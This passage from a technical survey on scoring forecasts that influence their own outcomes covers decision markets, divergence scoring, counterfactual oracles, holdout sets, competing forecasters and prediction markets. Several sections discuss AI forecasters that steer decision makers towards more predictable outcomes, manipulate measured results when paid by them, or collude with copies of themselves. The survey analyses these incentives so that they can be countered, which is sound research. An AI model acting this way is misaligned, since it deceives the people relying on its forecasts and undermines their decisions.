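The average over both rows is about \$2,260. If the adviser lowered its mean for A to 1%, this average would rise by \$94, whether or not the report changed the government's choice. But an honest adviser has to accept a 1% chance of losing tens of thousands of dollars. With 0.1% exploration, the deductions for budget B would be ten times as large. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by the same group (Chen, Kash and colleagues), proves that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that passes this kind of risk to a third party.

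These results assume an adviser that cares only about its average payment. A cautious adviser would also care about how much its deductions vary. Their standard deviation is about \$6,900 when budget A is the favourite and about \$20,700 when B is, because the weight of 100 falls on A in the second case, and A's growth is harder to predict. This gives the adviser a new reason to steer the government towards A, the opposite of what the ordinary CRPS rewards.

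An AI system in training receives scores rather than money, but large, rare scores still slow its learning. At 1% exploration, the system sees the result of the less favoured budget about once in a hundred decisions. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates agents that learn from scores from this family when each agent holds only part of the relevant information.

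Exploration also helps a system that is not trying to steer anyone. If the system mistakenly forecasts 1% growth under budget A, so the government always chooses B, it never gets the data that would correct its mistake. Boeken and colleagues show that a single round of retraining with unlimited data gives the accurate forecast for every action if every budget has some chance of being chosen and the target is forecast-invariant, meaning that it does not move when the forecast changes.

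A decision maker may not be willing to act at random. In the budget example, 1% exploration lowers expected growth by only 0.005 percentage points, but one time in a hundred the government has to adopt a budget that it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues concede that a commitment to do this may not be credible. A website that tests page layouts on thousands of visitors can easily make such a commitment, but it is hard for a finance ministry or a surgeon. The payment formula also requires the exact probability of the action taken. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased version of the score exists if the decision maker has to estimate that probability.

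### Paying by results

A decision maker unwilling to randomise can pay the adviser according to how well things turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser that recommends an action and predicts its result, and a decision maker that always follows the recommendation. Their simplest solution is to give the adviser a share of the proceeds. If the government pays \$1,000 per percentage point of growth, the adviser expects \$2,000 under budget A and \$1,500 under budget B, so it recommends A.

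A fixed share leaves the forecast almost unconstrained. The adviser earns the same whether it reports N(2, 3²) or N(7, 0.1²) for A, since either report leads the government to choose A. If the target is forecast-invariant and the decision maker takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, this payment is proper but not strictly proper (Boeken and colleagues, Theorem 3). No report does better than an accurate one, but many false reports do equally well.

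Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to elicit a little more by selling shares, or fractions of shares, at rising prices. Suppose each share pays \$1,000 per point of growth, and the price rises steadily from zero so that $q$ shares cost $q^2/2$ thousand dollars in total. An adviser that expects growth of $\mu$ has an expected profit of $q\mu - q^2/2$ thousand dollars, which is highest at $q=\mu$. Under budget A it buys 2 shares and expects to make \$2,000. Under budget B it would buy 1.5 shares and expect to make \$1,125. It therefore recommends A, and the decision maker can infer from the 2 shares it buys that it expects 2% growth. This price schedule works as long as expected growth is positive.

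Oesterheld and Conitzer prove (Theorem 3.1) that, apart from edge cases, a payment that always rewards the best recommendation can't also give the adviser a strict reason to report more about the outcome distribution than its expected utility, such as its spread. If it did, the adviser would gain from recommending actions with predictable results, and this gain would outweigh the difference between two actions that were almost equally good. In their illustration, the best action is equally likely to lead to any of several outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. With ten outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.9 for the good action and zero for the bad one.

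The theorem assumes that the decision maker cares only about expected utility. Some decision makers also dislike uncertainty for its own sake, and then a penalty for forecast errors can match their preferences exactly. Suppose the government values a budget at its mean growth minus $k$ times the variance. It can ask the adviser for a mean $m$ and pay

$$y - k(y-m)^2.$$

The adviser's expected payment is highest when the reported $m$ is the true mean, and it then equals the mean minus $k$ times the variance, which is also the government's valuation. With $k=0.05$, budget A is worth 1.55 and budget B 1.45, so both prefer A. With $k=0.1$, they are worth 1.1 and 1.4, so both prefer B. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for finitely many outcomes. A score that always rewards the recommendation the decision maker would want exists if and only if some convex function of the outcome distribution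 represents the decision maker's preferences (with a technical condition on its slopes). Under any proper score, the expected reward for an honest forecast is a function of this kind. An adviser's preference for predictable outcomes is therefore a problem only when it differs from the decision maker's.

Rewarding an adviser by results has another drawback when the adviser is an AI system. The system gains from anything that raises measured growth, so it has an incentive to manipulate the growth figures or to act in ways other than giving advice, if it can. Oracle AI was appealing because a system could make predictions without pursuing goals of its own, but a share in the outcome gives the system a goal.

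### A small bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues get around Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit by assuming that no two actions are almost equally good. Their Theorem 4 applies when the decision maker knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some $\Delta$. They suggest that this may be reasonable for a single high-risk, high-reward choice, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign. With utility $U$ and a strictly proper score both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with the score written as a reward $S'$, the adviser receives

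$$U + \Delta \cdot S'.$$

The bonus for accuracy can't exceed $\Delta$, so it can't make up for what the adviser loses by steering the decision maker to a worse action. Once the adviser has led the decision maker to the best action, it earns the highest bonus by forecasting that action's result accurately.

For the two budgets, we can write the payment as growth minus $c$ times the CRPS. An honest adviser expects $2 - 1.69c$ under A and $1.5 - 0.56c$ under B, so it prefers A when $c$ is below about 0.44. But the government doesn't know these numbers when it sets $c$. Suppose it knows only that the budgets differ by more than 0.4 points of expected growth, and it counts growth below −10% as −10% and growth above 10% as 10%. Scaling both parts of the payment as the theorem requires gives $c = 0.02$.

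At \$1,000 per point, this is a weak incentive. An adviser that reported a standard deviation of 2 for budget A instead of 3 would lose about \$1 on average, while chance variation in growth moves its pay by about \$3,000 in a typical year. A human adviser would hardly bother to get the spread right for \$1, and a system that learned only from its total pay would need an enormous amount of data to detect the difference.

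If the assumed gap is wrong, the government's loss is still limited. The adviser will steer the government away from the best action only if the other action's lower CRPS entropy is worth at least as much to the adviser as the lost growth, so the government loses at most $c$ times the difference in entropy. For outcomes within a 20-point range, the CRPS entropy is at most 5, so with $c = 0.02$ the government loses at most 0.1 points of expected growth, however close the two budgets are. A larger $c$ gives the adviser a stronger reason to be accurate but raises this limit in proportion.

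The log score of a density has no such limit because its entropy has no lower bound, which is also why Theorem 4 excludes it. With $c = 0.02$, an adviser would gain from steering only if the alternative were extremely predictable, such as an action that fixes the outcome at an exact value, as a price control might.

Under this payment, the forecasts for the rejected actions remain unreliable. The adviser can report anything for budget B that keeps it below A, so a government that later had to abandon A couldn't rely on the forecast for B. No payment can avoid this when the choice is deterministic, because the outcome gives no information about the actions not taken. Paying on an estimate of the divergence, or having several advisers compete in a zero-sum contest, can remove the reward for steering without randomising the choice. But a decision maker can test its forecasts for every option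 only if it is willing to try each of them.

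## Scores that remove the reward for influence

A forecaster with influence gains from misreporting because its expected loss includes the entropy of the outcomes, and its report can lower that entropy. An office that wants honest forecasts can try to remove the entropy from the score, or it can apply an ordinary proper score only to forecasts that have little or no effect on the outcome.

### Scoring the divergence alone

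If the office subtracts the entropy from the expected loss, only the divergence is left. Boeken and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that no forecast has a lower divergence than an accurate one, if an accurate one exists. Under a strictly proper score, the divergence is zero only if the forecast matches the outcomes that follow it. A conditional forecast has to match only for actions the decision maker might take. The theorem does not require forecast-invariance, so it also covers an inflation forecast that unions read before they settle wages.

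The office can't calculate the divergence directly, because it doesn't know how outcomes respond to the forecast. But it can use the outcomes to estimate the divergence. The estimate can be very noisy as long as it is right on average (Corollary 1), because noise does not change which forecast has the lowest expected loss.

Lemma 1 supplies such estimates for the Brier score and for the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. For a single quantity the energy score is the CRPS, and the estimate from outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is

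$$\hat d = \frac1n\sum_{i}\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y_i) \;-\; \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}|y_i-y_j|.$$

The score is the average CRPS minus half the average distance between two different outcomes. Half the expected distance between two independent outcomes equals the CRPS entropy, so on average the subtraction leaves only the divergence.

Suppose the office publishes N(100, 10²) as its forecast of the house-price index in each of three towns. The three markets respond to the forecast in the same way but otherwise move independently, and the index ends at 90, 100 and 120. The CRPS values are 6.02, 2.34 and 14.53, which average 7.63. The distances between pairs of outcomes are 10, 20 and 30, and half their average is 10, so the score is 7.63 − 10 = −2.37. The score can be negative even though the true divergence never is, because an unbiased estimate of a value close to zero must sometimes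 fall below zero.

The next table returns to the market where the true standard deviation is $5 + 0.5s$ when the office publishes $s$.

| Published spread | Spread that follows | Expected CRPS | Half the mean distance between outcomes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4.37 | 4.23 | 0.14 |
| 1.27 | 5.63 | 3.89 | 3.18 | 0.71 |

The ordinary CRPS rewards the report of 1.27. Subtracting the entropy makes that report the worst of the three and the accurate report the best.

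### Why one outcome is not enough

For a yes/no question with two observed outcomes, the Brier estimate simplifies to the product of the two errors, $(p-y_1)(p-y_2)$. If the outcomes are independent and each has probability $q$ of being yes, the product averages $(p-q)^2$, which is the divergence. With only one observed outcome, the office would have to square a single error, and the average would again include the entropy, $q(1-q)$.

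No other formula avoids this, because for a given report $p$, the expected value of any score that uses one outcome is linear in $q$. A linear function can't be zero at $q=p$ and positive on both sides, as the divergence must be.

The method therefore can't grade a forecast of next year's GDP, which has only one outcome. Outcomes from earlier years can't be used as substitutes, because each followed a different forecast. The office also can't subtract the forecast's own entropy, because under the CRPS the forecaster could then lower its loss without limit by publishing wider and wider distributions. Divergence scoring is better suited to a hospital that gives the same risk figure to 200 similar patients.

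Those patients' outcomes also need to be independent. House prices in different towns are not independent, because they all depend on the same interest rates. If the outcomes are normal with a correlation of $\rho$, the subtraction removes only a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ of the CRPS entropy. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes 71%. The best report in the market above is then a standard deviation of 4.6, which is better than 1.27 but still less than half the accurate figure.

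Whether the office can estimate a score's entropy without bias depends on the score. The average of any formula applied to $n$ yes/no outcomes is a polynomial in $q$. The Brier entropy is a polynomial, but the entropy of the log score contains logarithms and that of the interval score has kinks. Neither entropy has an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of outcomes unless the office assumes something about the shape of the distribution. If it knows that the outcomes are normal, it can estimate the entropy of all three continuous scores without bias from two or more outcomes, though the CRPS needs no assumption about shape.

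Boeken and colleagues tested the Brier version on simulated data from their earlier example, in which two options succeed 50% and 25% of the time and the decision maker sometimes chooses between them by coin toss. They compared the accurate forecast with one that was 20 percentage points too high for both options, using samples of 2 to 46 cases. The corrected estimate was right on average, but a simpler one, which squares the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, was biased in small samples.

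That bias brings back some of the reward for influence, because the simpler estimate leaves $1/n$ of the entropy in the score. In the example where the true probability of high inflation is $0.42 + 0.3p$, the best report with ten outcomes would be 0.606 instead of 0.6. Noise is a bigger problem than this small bias. A 20-point error in the forecast adds 0.04 to the expected score. With ten outcomes and a true probability of 50%, the estimate for an accurate forecast has a standard deviation of 0.037, so chance often hides an error of that size.

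In the same example without the coin toss, Boeken and colleagues found that the divergence still rewarded an accurate forecast for the option taken, but the score that divides by the action's probability did not.

### What the entropy term was good for

The entropy term also rewards forecasters for finding things out. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of complications and the other half have a 50% risk. A forecaster that gives every patient a 30% risk has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, while one that gives each group its actual risk has a loss of 0.17. If the hospital measures divergence by pooling all patients who receive the same forecast, both forecasters have a divergence of zero, so they do equally well on divergence alone.

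*Proper Calibeating* (2026) similarly splits the average score over many periods into a calibration score and a refinement score, for any proper scoring rule. The calibration score compares each forecast with the average outcome over the periods in which the forecaster issued it. The refinement score measures how far the individual outcomes are from that average. Divergence scoring is close to rewarding calibration alone.

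The hospital can recover part of the lost incentive by measuring the divergence separately for each group of patients who share known characteristics. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. The 30% forecast would then receive a penalty of 0.04 in each group. But the hospital needs at least two patients in every group, and it can't reward the forecaster for noticing a risk factor that the hospital doesn't record.

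Divergence scoring also gives all accurate forecasts the same score. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have a divergence of zero. This removes the Brier score's incentive to forecast 100%, which nearly guaranteed a run, but it gives the newspaper's AI no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

### A fixed fee and an audit

Chan considers a penalty for misreporting on top of the score. An event has probability $p$ before anyone makes a forecast. In the "drift" model, a forecast of $\hat p$ changes the probability to $\alpha\hat p + (1-\alpha)p$. An auditor then examines the forecaster. The expected penalty from this audit is zero if $\hat p = p$ and increases with the gap between them.

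If the forecaster also receives a strictly proper score, no audit penalty is large enough to make it honest, except when $p$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. However large the penalty, a small enough misreport gains more than it costs, as with the divergence. Under the Brier score with an expected penalty of $A(\hat p-p)^2$, the best report, if it lies between 0 and 1, is

$$\hat p = p + \frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{2-4\alpha+2A}.$$

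The inflation example is a case of this model with $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. Without an audit the formula gives 0.675, as before. It gives 0.621 when $A = 1$ and 0.603 when $A = 10$.

Chan's solution replaces the proper score with a constant fee minus the audit penalty. The outcome then doesn't affect the forecaster's pay, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing it and can earn more only by reducing the expected penalty, which means reporting $p$.

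A penalty that grows with the distance from $p$ requires an auditor who can tell how far the report is from $p$, as Chan acknowledges. An auditor might learn this from a bank's internal documents, if the bank's analysts wrote down what they really believed. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could add one to the training loss, but would need to know $p$ to calculate it.

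It is also unclear which forecast the audit should treat as honest. In Chan's "reversion" model, a confident forecast pulls the probability towards 50%, for example because supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the candidate's chance is 80% before any forecast, Chan's scheme rewards a forecast of 80%, after which the candidate wins only 69% of the time. If the forecast were about 73%, the candidate would win about 73% of the time. Divergence scoring rewards that forecast, and it uses the outcomes as its audit, so it doesn't need an auditor who already knows the answer.

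### Forecasts that nobody reads

Both schemes change how the forecaster is scored. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which receives a proper score only when nobody sees its forecast.

1. The user asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle commits to an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and it happens with some small probability $e$.
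3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle according to the score.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Let $G_0$ be the distribution of outcomes when nobody reads the forecast. The oracle's expected loss is $e\,S(F,G_0)$. Since $G_0$ does not depend on $F$, any strictly proper score, such as the log score or the CRPS, makes $G_0$ the best report. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual and counterfactual worlds side by side and also concludes that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens there.

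After an erasure, the user must not put the same question to a second oracle, or the first one will forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The outcome also has to be measurable after an erasure. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even though nobody has seen the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 after the network published a forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

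The main limitation of this design is that the oracle gives honest answers about a world in which nobody reads them, and those answers may not hold once someone does. For the inflation question, the oracle would report 57%, and publishing that report would raise the true probability to 59.1%. That may be close enough, but it would not be if readers reacted strongly.

Sometimes people want to know what would happen if no forecast were published. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the published risk, a risk score that accounts for its own effect might settle at 30%. The doctor would then treat the patient only mildly, which would make the risk 30%. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs the 50% figure.

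### How many forecasts to withhold

An oracle that learns only from erasures learns slowly if they are rare, but making them more common leaves people without a forecast more often. An office that makes one inflation forecast a year and withholds a tenth of them would get about one score per decade.

Medical risk scores offer more room, because a hospital can withhold them from some patients and not others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose to withhold the score from a random "holdout" group and use only that group to update the model. With $N$ patients in total and $n$ in the holdout group, the expected cost is

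$$k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n),$$

where $k_1$ is the cost per patient without a score and $k_2(n)$ is the cost per patient with a score trained on $n$ people. A larger group makes the score better for everyone else, but with diminishing returns.

They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one estimation method put the best holdout group at 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia overall. Another method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the total hardly changes near the optimum. The estimates combine published trial figures with synthetic data because the original patient data were unavailable. If the model's squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the best group size grows only with the square root of the population, so large health systems can hold out a smaller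 share of patients.

Withholding a useful score from a holdout group of pregnant women is hard to defend on its own, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that retraining without a holdout group is worse. They say that when doctors treat patients because of the score, the risk factors look harmless in the new data, so the next model underestimates the risk for everybody. Their argument assumes that doctors treat the holdout group as if the score did not exist, which may stop being true once doctors have learned what the score tends to flag.

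*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the system's planning model, so that users receive every real answer. The system then relies on its own model of what happens when nobody reads the answer, and there are no real erasures that could reveal a mistake in that model.

### Sealed forecasts and short horizons

An office can also seal a forecast until the outcome is known. If it seals every forecast for a trial period, it can score all of them, but nobody can use them in the meantime. Sealing is therefore a good way to test skill before release, but a poor way to run a forecasting service.

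A sealed forecast can also accompany a published one. Suppose the office publishes its inflation forecast and then asks a second system for a sealed forecast of inflation given that publication. The sealed forecast is about actual inflation after the publication, and no one reacts to it, so a proper score rewards honesty. The sealed score must not reward the system that wrote the published forecast, because that system could publish something that makes inflation easy to predict and then score well on the sealed forecast. The two systems also should not be identical copies, since the sealed copy might treat its own report as evidence of what the other had published.

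Shortening the forecast horizon gives a public forecast less time to affect the outcome. Bracher and co-authors used short horizons for this reason in their Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland. Next week's cases mostly reflect infections that have already happened.

The benefit is roughly proportional to the reduction in influence. If the slope of the response map were 0.3 for a forecast a year ahead and 0.02 for one a week ahead, the largest possible error under the Brier score would fall from 15 percentage points to 1. But a government planning hospital capacity needs to look further ahead than a week, and in some settings no horizon is short enough, because people such as traders and bank depositors can react within minutes.

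Short horizons also fail if the forecaster looks beyond the current question. This week's forecast may have no effect on this week's cases but still change behaviour in a way that makes next month's cases easier to predict. A system that maximises its total score over many weeks has a reason to exploit that. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a related point about another of their designs, an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. They say its reward must depend only on the current answer, because otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

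### Choosing among accurate forecasts

More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposed separating the forecasting from the choice of what to publish. Developers would train a system on a fixed dataset and never adjust it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its published forecasts. People could then ask it what would happen if they published 10%, 60% or 90%. Each question has a single answer, and people, rather than the system, choose which figure to publish.

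A separate program would then look for a figure that comes true, or the closest one if none does. If several do, it would choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Under this rule, the newspaper would publish the 10% forecast. This is the first of these schemes to give a reason for preferring that forecast, and the reason comes from the people who wrote the rule, not from the score. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but not a complete algorithm, so it is still unknown whether training can produce one.

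Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because the answer "describes the wrong world" once someone has read it. But Heitzig also worries that a system allowed to choose among accurate answers could learn to choose those that favour outcomes it prefers. In the paper's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will see the reply. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if given.

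Heitzig's oracle uses a fixed rule to choose the range it reports. In the simplest version, it starts from the probability of success if it gives no answer, which is 40% in the example. It then works out what the probability would be if it announced 40%, which is 31%, then what it would be if it announced 31%, which is 23%, and so on until the figures settle at 10%. It reports the range from 10% to 40%. This version assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the single figures in it. A more even-handed rule includes every accurate forecast and gives 10% to 90% in the example, which would tell the founder very little.

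The narrower range leaves out the two optimistic forecasts, although either would also have come true. Whoever adopted the rule made that choice, not the oracle, and the founder may be worse off as a result. The rule also depends on estimates of how people would react to many answers the oracle never gives, and only the answer it does give is ever tested against an outcome.

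## Several forecasters and prediction markets

Removing the entropy from a score usually takes several outcomes for each forecast, because a single outcome does not show how unpredictable it was. The office can instead have two forecasters predict the same outcome and pay each for beating the other. The difficulty of predicting the outcome then cancels out.

### Paying the difference between two scores

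Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, charges each forecaster its own loss minus the average loss of its rivals. Suppose two forecasters publish $F_1$ and $F_2$, and the outcome follows $G$. Under the CRPS, the first one's expected net loss is

$$\Big[H(G)+\int (F_1-G)^2dx\Big]-\Big[H(G)+\int (F_2-G)^2dx\Big]=\int (F_1-G)^2dx-\int (F_2-G)^2dx.$$

The entropy $H(G)$ appears in both brackets and cancels. A more predictable outcome helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an advantage from it.

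In the earlier budget example, growth follows N(2, 3²) under budget A and N(1.5, 1²) under budget B. A single adviser could cut its expected CRPS from 1.69 to 0.56 by understating growth under budget A. Now suppose the government has two advisers. It considers only the more favourable forecast for each budget, then chooses the budget with the better one. If the second adviser is honest, the first has the following options.

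| First adviser's report | Budget chosen | Own CRPS | Rival's CRPS | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for both | A | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0 |
| Mean for A lowered to 1% | A | 1.79 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| Mean for B raised to just over 2% | B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

A forecaster can no longer change the decision by understating A, because the rival's honest forecast keeps A in the lead. Overstating B still changes it, but the honest rival then has the better forecast for B.

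Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. An adviser that makes a single forecast scores best by reporting 70%, which denies these patients the extra care. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care does not help, because outcomes are easier to predict at a 90% death rate than at a 20% rate, so the adviser exaggerates the risk of death under extra care. With two advisers rewarded by the difference in their scores, honest forecasts are optimal and the patients get the care.

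### What the theorems require

Hudson's main result (Theorem 2) covers two or more forecasters who all know the true distribution for every action. It assumes that the decision maker uses the rule from the budget example and that the underlying score is strictly proper and treats all outcomes alike. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it likes best, and each forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about that action. Forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about the other actions, because those forecasts aren't scored. The decision maker doesn't have to write down its preferences, which it would have to do if it paid an adviser by results.

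The proof relies on what each forecaster could win by changing their own forecast. If both advisers understated budget A, either could report A honestly, get it chosen and win 0.09. If one of them overstated B, the other could forecast B honestly without changing the choice and win 0.07. Neither situation can therefore be an equilibrium.

A government might not want to ignore the less favourable forecast when its advisers disagree. Under Theorem 3, it can average the forecasts instead if it has only two advisers and its preferences satisfy the independence axiom, as expected-utility preferences do. With three or more advisers, one honest adviser may be unable to correct the average enough. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* solves this by leaving one randomly chosen adviser out of the average with some small probability.

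Theorem 5 shows that any scoring rule that treats actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically and achieves this kind of honesty must give each forecaster its own score minus its rivals' average score, up to a term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson infers that incentives for this kind of honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The decision maker may also want reliable forecasts for actions it will probably not take. Chen, Kash and colleagues' method for a single adviser requires a positive probability for every action, including terrible ones. With competing forecasters, the decision maker can limit randomisation to the actions it finds acceptable. Under mild conditions on how it randomises, forecasts are honest for every action that has some chance of being chosen (Lemma 8), and the decision maker gives each action the same probability as it would have if it had known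 the truth (Theorem 9). It never has to divide a score by a small probability, so it avoids the enormous payments.

Real decisions also have many details, and a forecaster could influence any detail that the list of actions leaves out. Covering these details can require a long list, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half would lead to the better result. For 1,000 actions, this takes about ten comparisons.

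### When there is only one forecast to publish

The same idea works for an office that publishes a single inflation or house-price forecast, but the order of the forecasts matters. Suppose the office publishes one system's forecast and then asks a second system, which has read it, for a sealed forecast of the kind described earlier. The second system cannot influence the outcome, so it reports honestly and its divergence is zero. The first system's net loss therefore equals its own divergence.

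In the market where the true standard deviation is $5+0.5s$, the first system's expected net loss is 0.71 if it publishes a spread of 1.27, and zero if it publishes the accurate spread of 10. The office can score the divergence with one outcome because the sealed forecast supplies the information that would otherwise require extra outcomes. All accurate forecasts earn the same, as they do under divergence scoring.

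If the second system has to commit before it sees the published forecast, the first can win by moving the outcome away from its rival's forecast. In the inflation question with a slope of 0.9, 60% is the only accurate forecast. If the rival has committed to 60%, the first system can publish 100%, which raises the true probability to 96%. Its divergence is 0.0016 and its rival's is 0.1296, so it wins by 0.128.

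### Training with competition

Hudson tested the rule on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker usually, but not always, took the action with the best forecast. Training used the log score, and gradients passed through the decision, so a network could learn to influence it.

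Without competition, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Once the forecast for an action was badly wrong, training pushed the network to keep the decision maker from choosing that action, so the error was never corrected.

Two versions of the competitive score prevented this. In the first, each network competed against a frozen copy of itself. The scores were always equal, but the gradient was not zero. If $\bar p$ is the copy's forecast, which the calculation treats as fixed, then

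$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[S(p,R(p))-S(\bar p,R(p))\Big]_{\bar p=p}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial p}(p,q),\qquad q=R(p).$$

The two influence terms cancel, which leaves the stop-gradient. In the second version, the network randomly switched off some of its units to make two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other. In both versions, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's utility kept rising.

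Another experiment started from networks that had already learned to influence the decision. Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more completely than cutting the gradient through the decision, a statistically significant difference. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as cutting the gradient, as expected from the formula. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecast gains if the decision maker takes the neglected action, and taking that action brings it back into the training data.

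The results barely changed when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters or first trained the networks on historical data. But the experiment used eight actions and a randomly generated world, a much simpler setting than a language model advising a government, and nobody appears to have repeated it at that scale.

### Collusion, copies and unequal information

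Two advisers whose net losses always add up to zero cannot both gain from a joint lie, but they also lose nothing by it. If both give budget A a falsely poor forecast, the government chooses B and each has a net loss of zero, the same as for honesty. The pact fails because either adviser could gain 0.09 by being honest about A. This incentive disappears if one company owns both advisers and cares only about their total, and it may be too weak if the advisers meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Any outside interest in budget B could then be enough to make them lie.

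When the forecasters are two copies of one AI system, their incentives depend on the decision theory they use. A copy that uses causal decision theory treats the other's report as fixed and reports honestly. A copy that uses evidential decision theory expects the other to make the same report, so it expects a net loss of zero whatever it reports. It therefore has no incentive to steer the government or to be accurate.

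The theorems require forecasters to share the same information, which copies do. When one forecaster knows more, it gains by steering the decision towards whatever its rival understands least. Suppose the second adviser is right about budget A but wrongly believes that growth under B would follow N(0.5, 1²). If the first adviser is honest, the government chooses A and neither adviser wins anything. If the first adviser exaggerates B's mean to just over 2%, the government chooses B. The first adviser's divergence is then 0.07 and its rival's is 0.27, so the first adviser wins by 0.20. Predictability no longer matters, but the government still ends up with the worse budget.

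The slightly different forecasts in Hudson's experiments did not lead to dishonesty, so small gaps in knowledge may be harmless, but Hudson leaves the general case open.

Paying for the difference in scores also differs from giving a prize to whoever scores best. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites work by Witkowski and co-authors showing that a winner-take-all prize leads forecasters to exaggerate. A contestant who needs to come first may prefer a bold forecast that occasionally wins to an honest one that usually finishes second.

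### Markets and small traders

A prediction market extends the competition to many forecasters. In a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced, the sponsor posts an opening forecast and anyone can replace the current forecast with their own. Each trader receives the previous forecast's loss minus the loss of their own, so they earn money if their forecast has the lower loss.

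Suppose the sponsor uses the CRPS and opens an inflation market at N(2, 2²). One trader changes the forecast to N(2.5, 1.5²), another changes it to N(3, 1²), and inflation turns out to be 3%.

| Forecast | CRPS | Paid to the trader who made the change |
|---|---|---|
| N(2, 2²), opening | 0.663 | – |
| N(2.5, 1.5²) | 0.416 | 0.246 |
| N(3, 1²) | 0.234 | 0.183 |

The intermediate losses cancel when we add up the payments, so the sponsor pays only the opening loss minus the final loss, however many people trade. This can't exceed the opening loss under the CRPS, but it has no limit under the log score of a density, because the final forecast could be an arbitrarily narrow spike at the right value.

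A market scoring rule has the unfavourable order described above, because the previous trader has already committed. In the inflation example with a slope of 0.3, a trader who expects to move last and finds the price at 50% does best by raising it to 67.5%, the same exaggerated forecast a lone forecaster would give. If the price is already at the accurate 60%, the last trader gains nothing by changing it. With a slope of 0.9, the last trader can gain even then, earning 0.128 by moving the price from 60% to 100%.

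Influence matters less when each trader can move the price only slightly. Oesterheld and colleagues study a simplified market in which all traders submit forecasts at once. The market forecast $\hat p$ is an average weighted by each trader's share of the capital, $w_n$, and each trader is paid according to its own score. They prove that in equilibrium

$$\|R(\hat p)-p_n\|\le \frac{w_n\,\|DR(\hat p)\|\,\|\nabla H(p_n)\|}{\gamma_{p_n}}.$$

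The limit on a trader's inaccuracy is the earlier limit for a single forecaster, multiplied by the trader's share. If all shares are small enough, the traders' forecasts, the market forecast and the true probabilities are all close together, so the market forecast is nearly a fixed point.

The theorem covers finitely many outcomes, but the same thing happens in the house-price market where the true standard deviation is $5+0.5s$. If buyers react to the average published spread and all traders have equal shares, the conditions for the best report are the same as for a single forecaster, except that the slope is divided by the number of traders.

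| Traders | Published spread, log score | Published spread, CRPS | Coverage of nominal 90% interval, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.40 | 1.27 | 29% |
| 2 | 7.90 | 3.90 | 64% |
| 10 | 9.52 | 8.22 | 86% |
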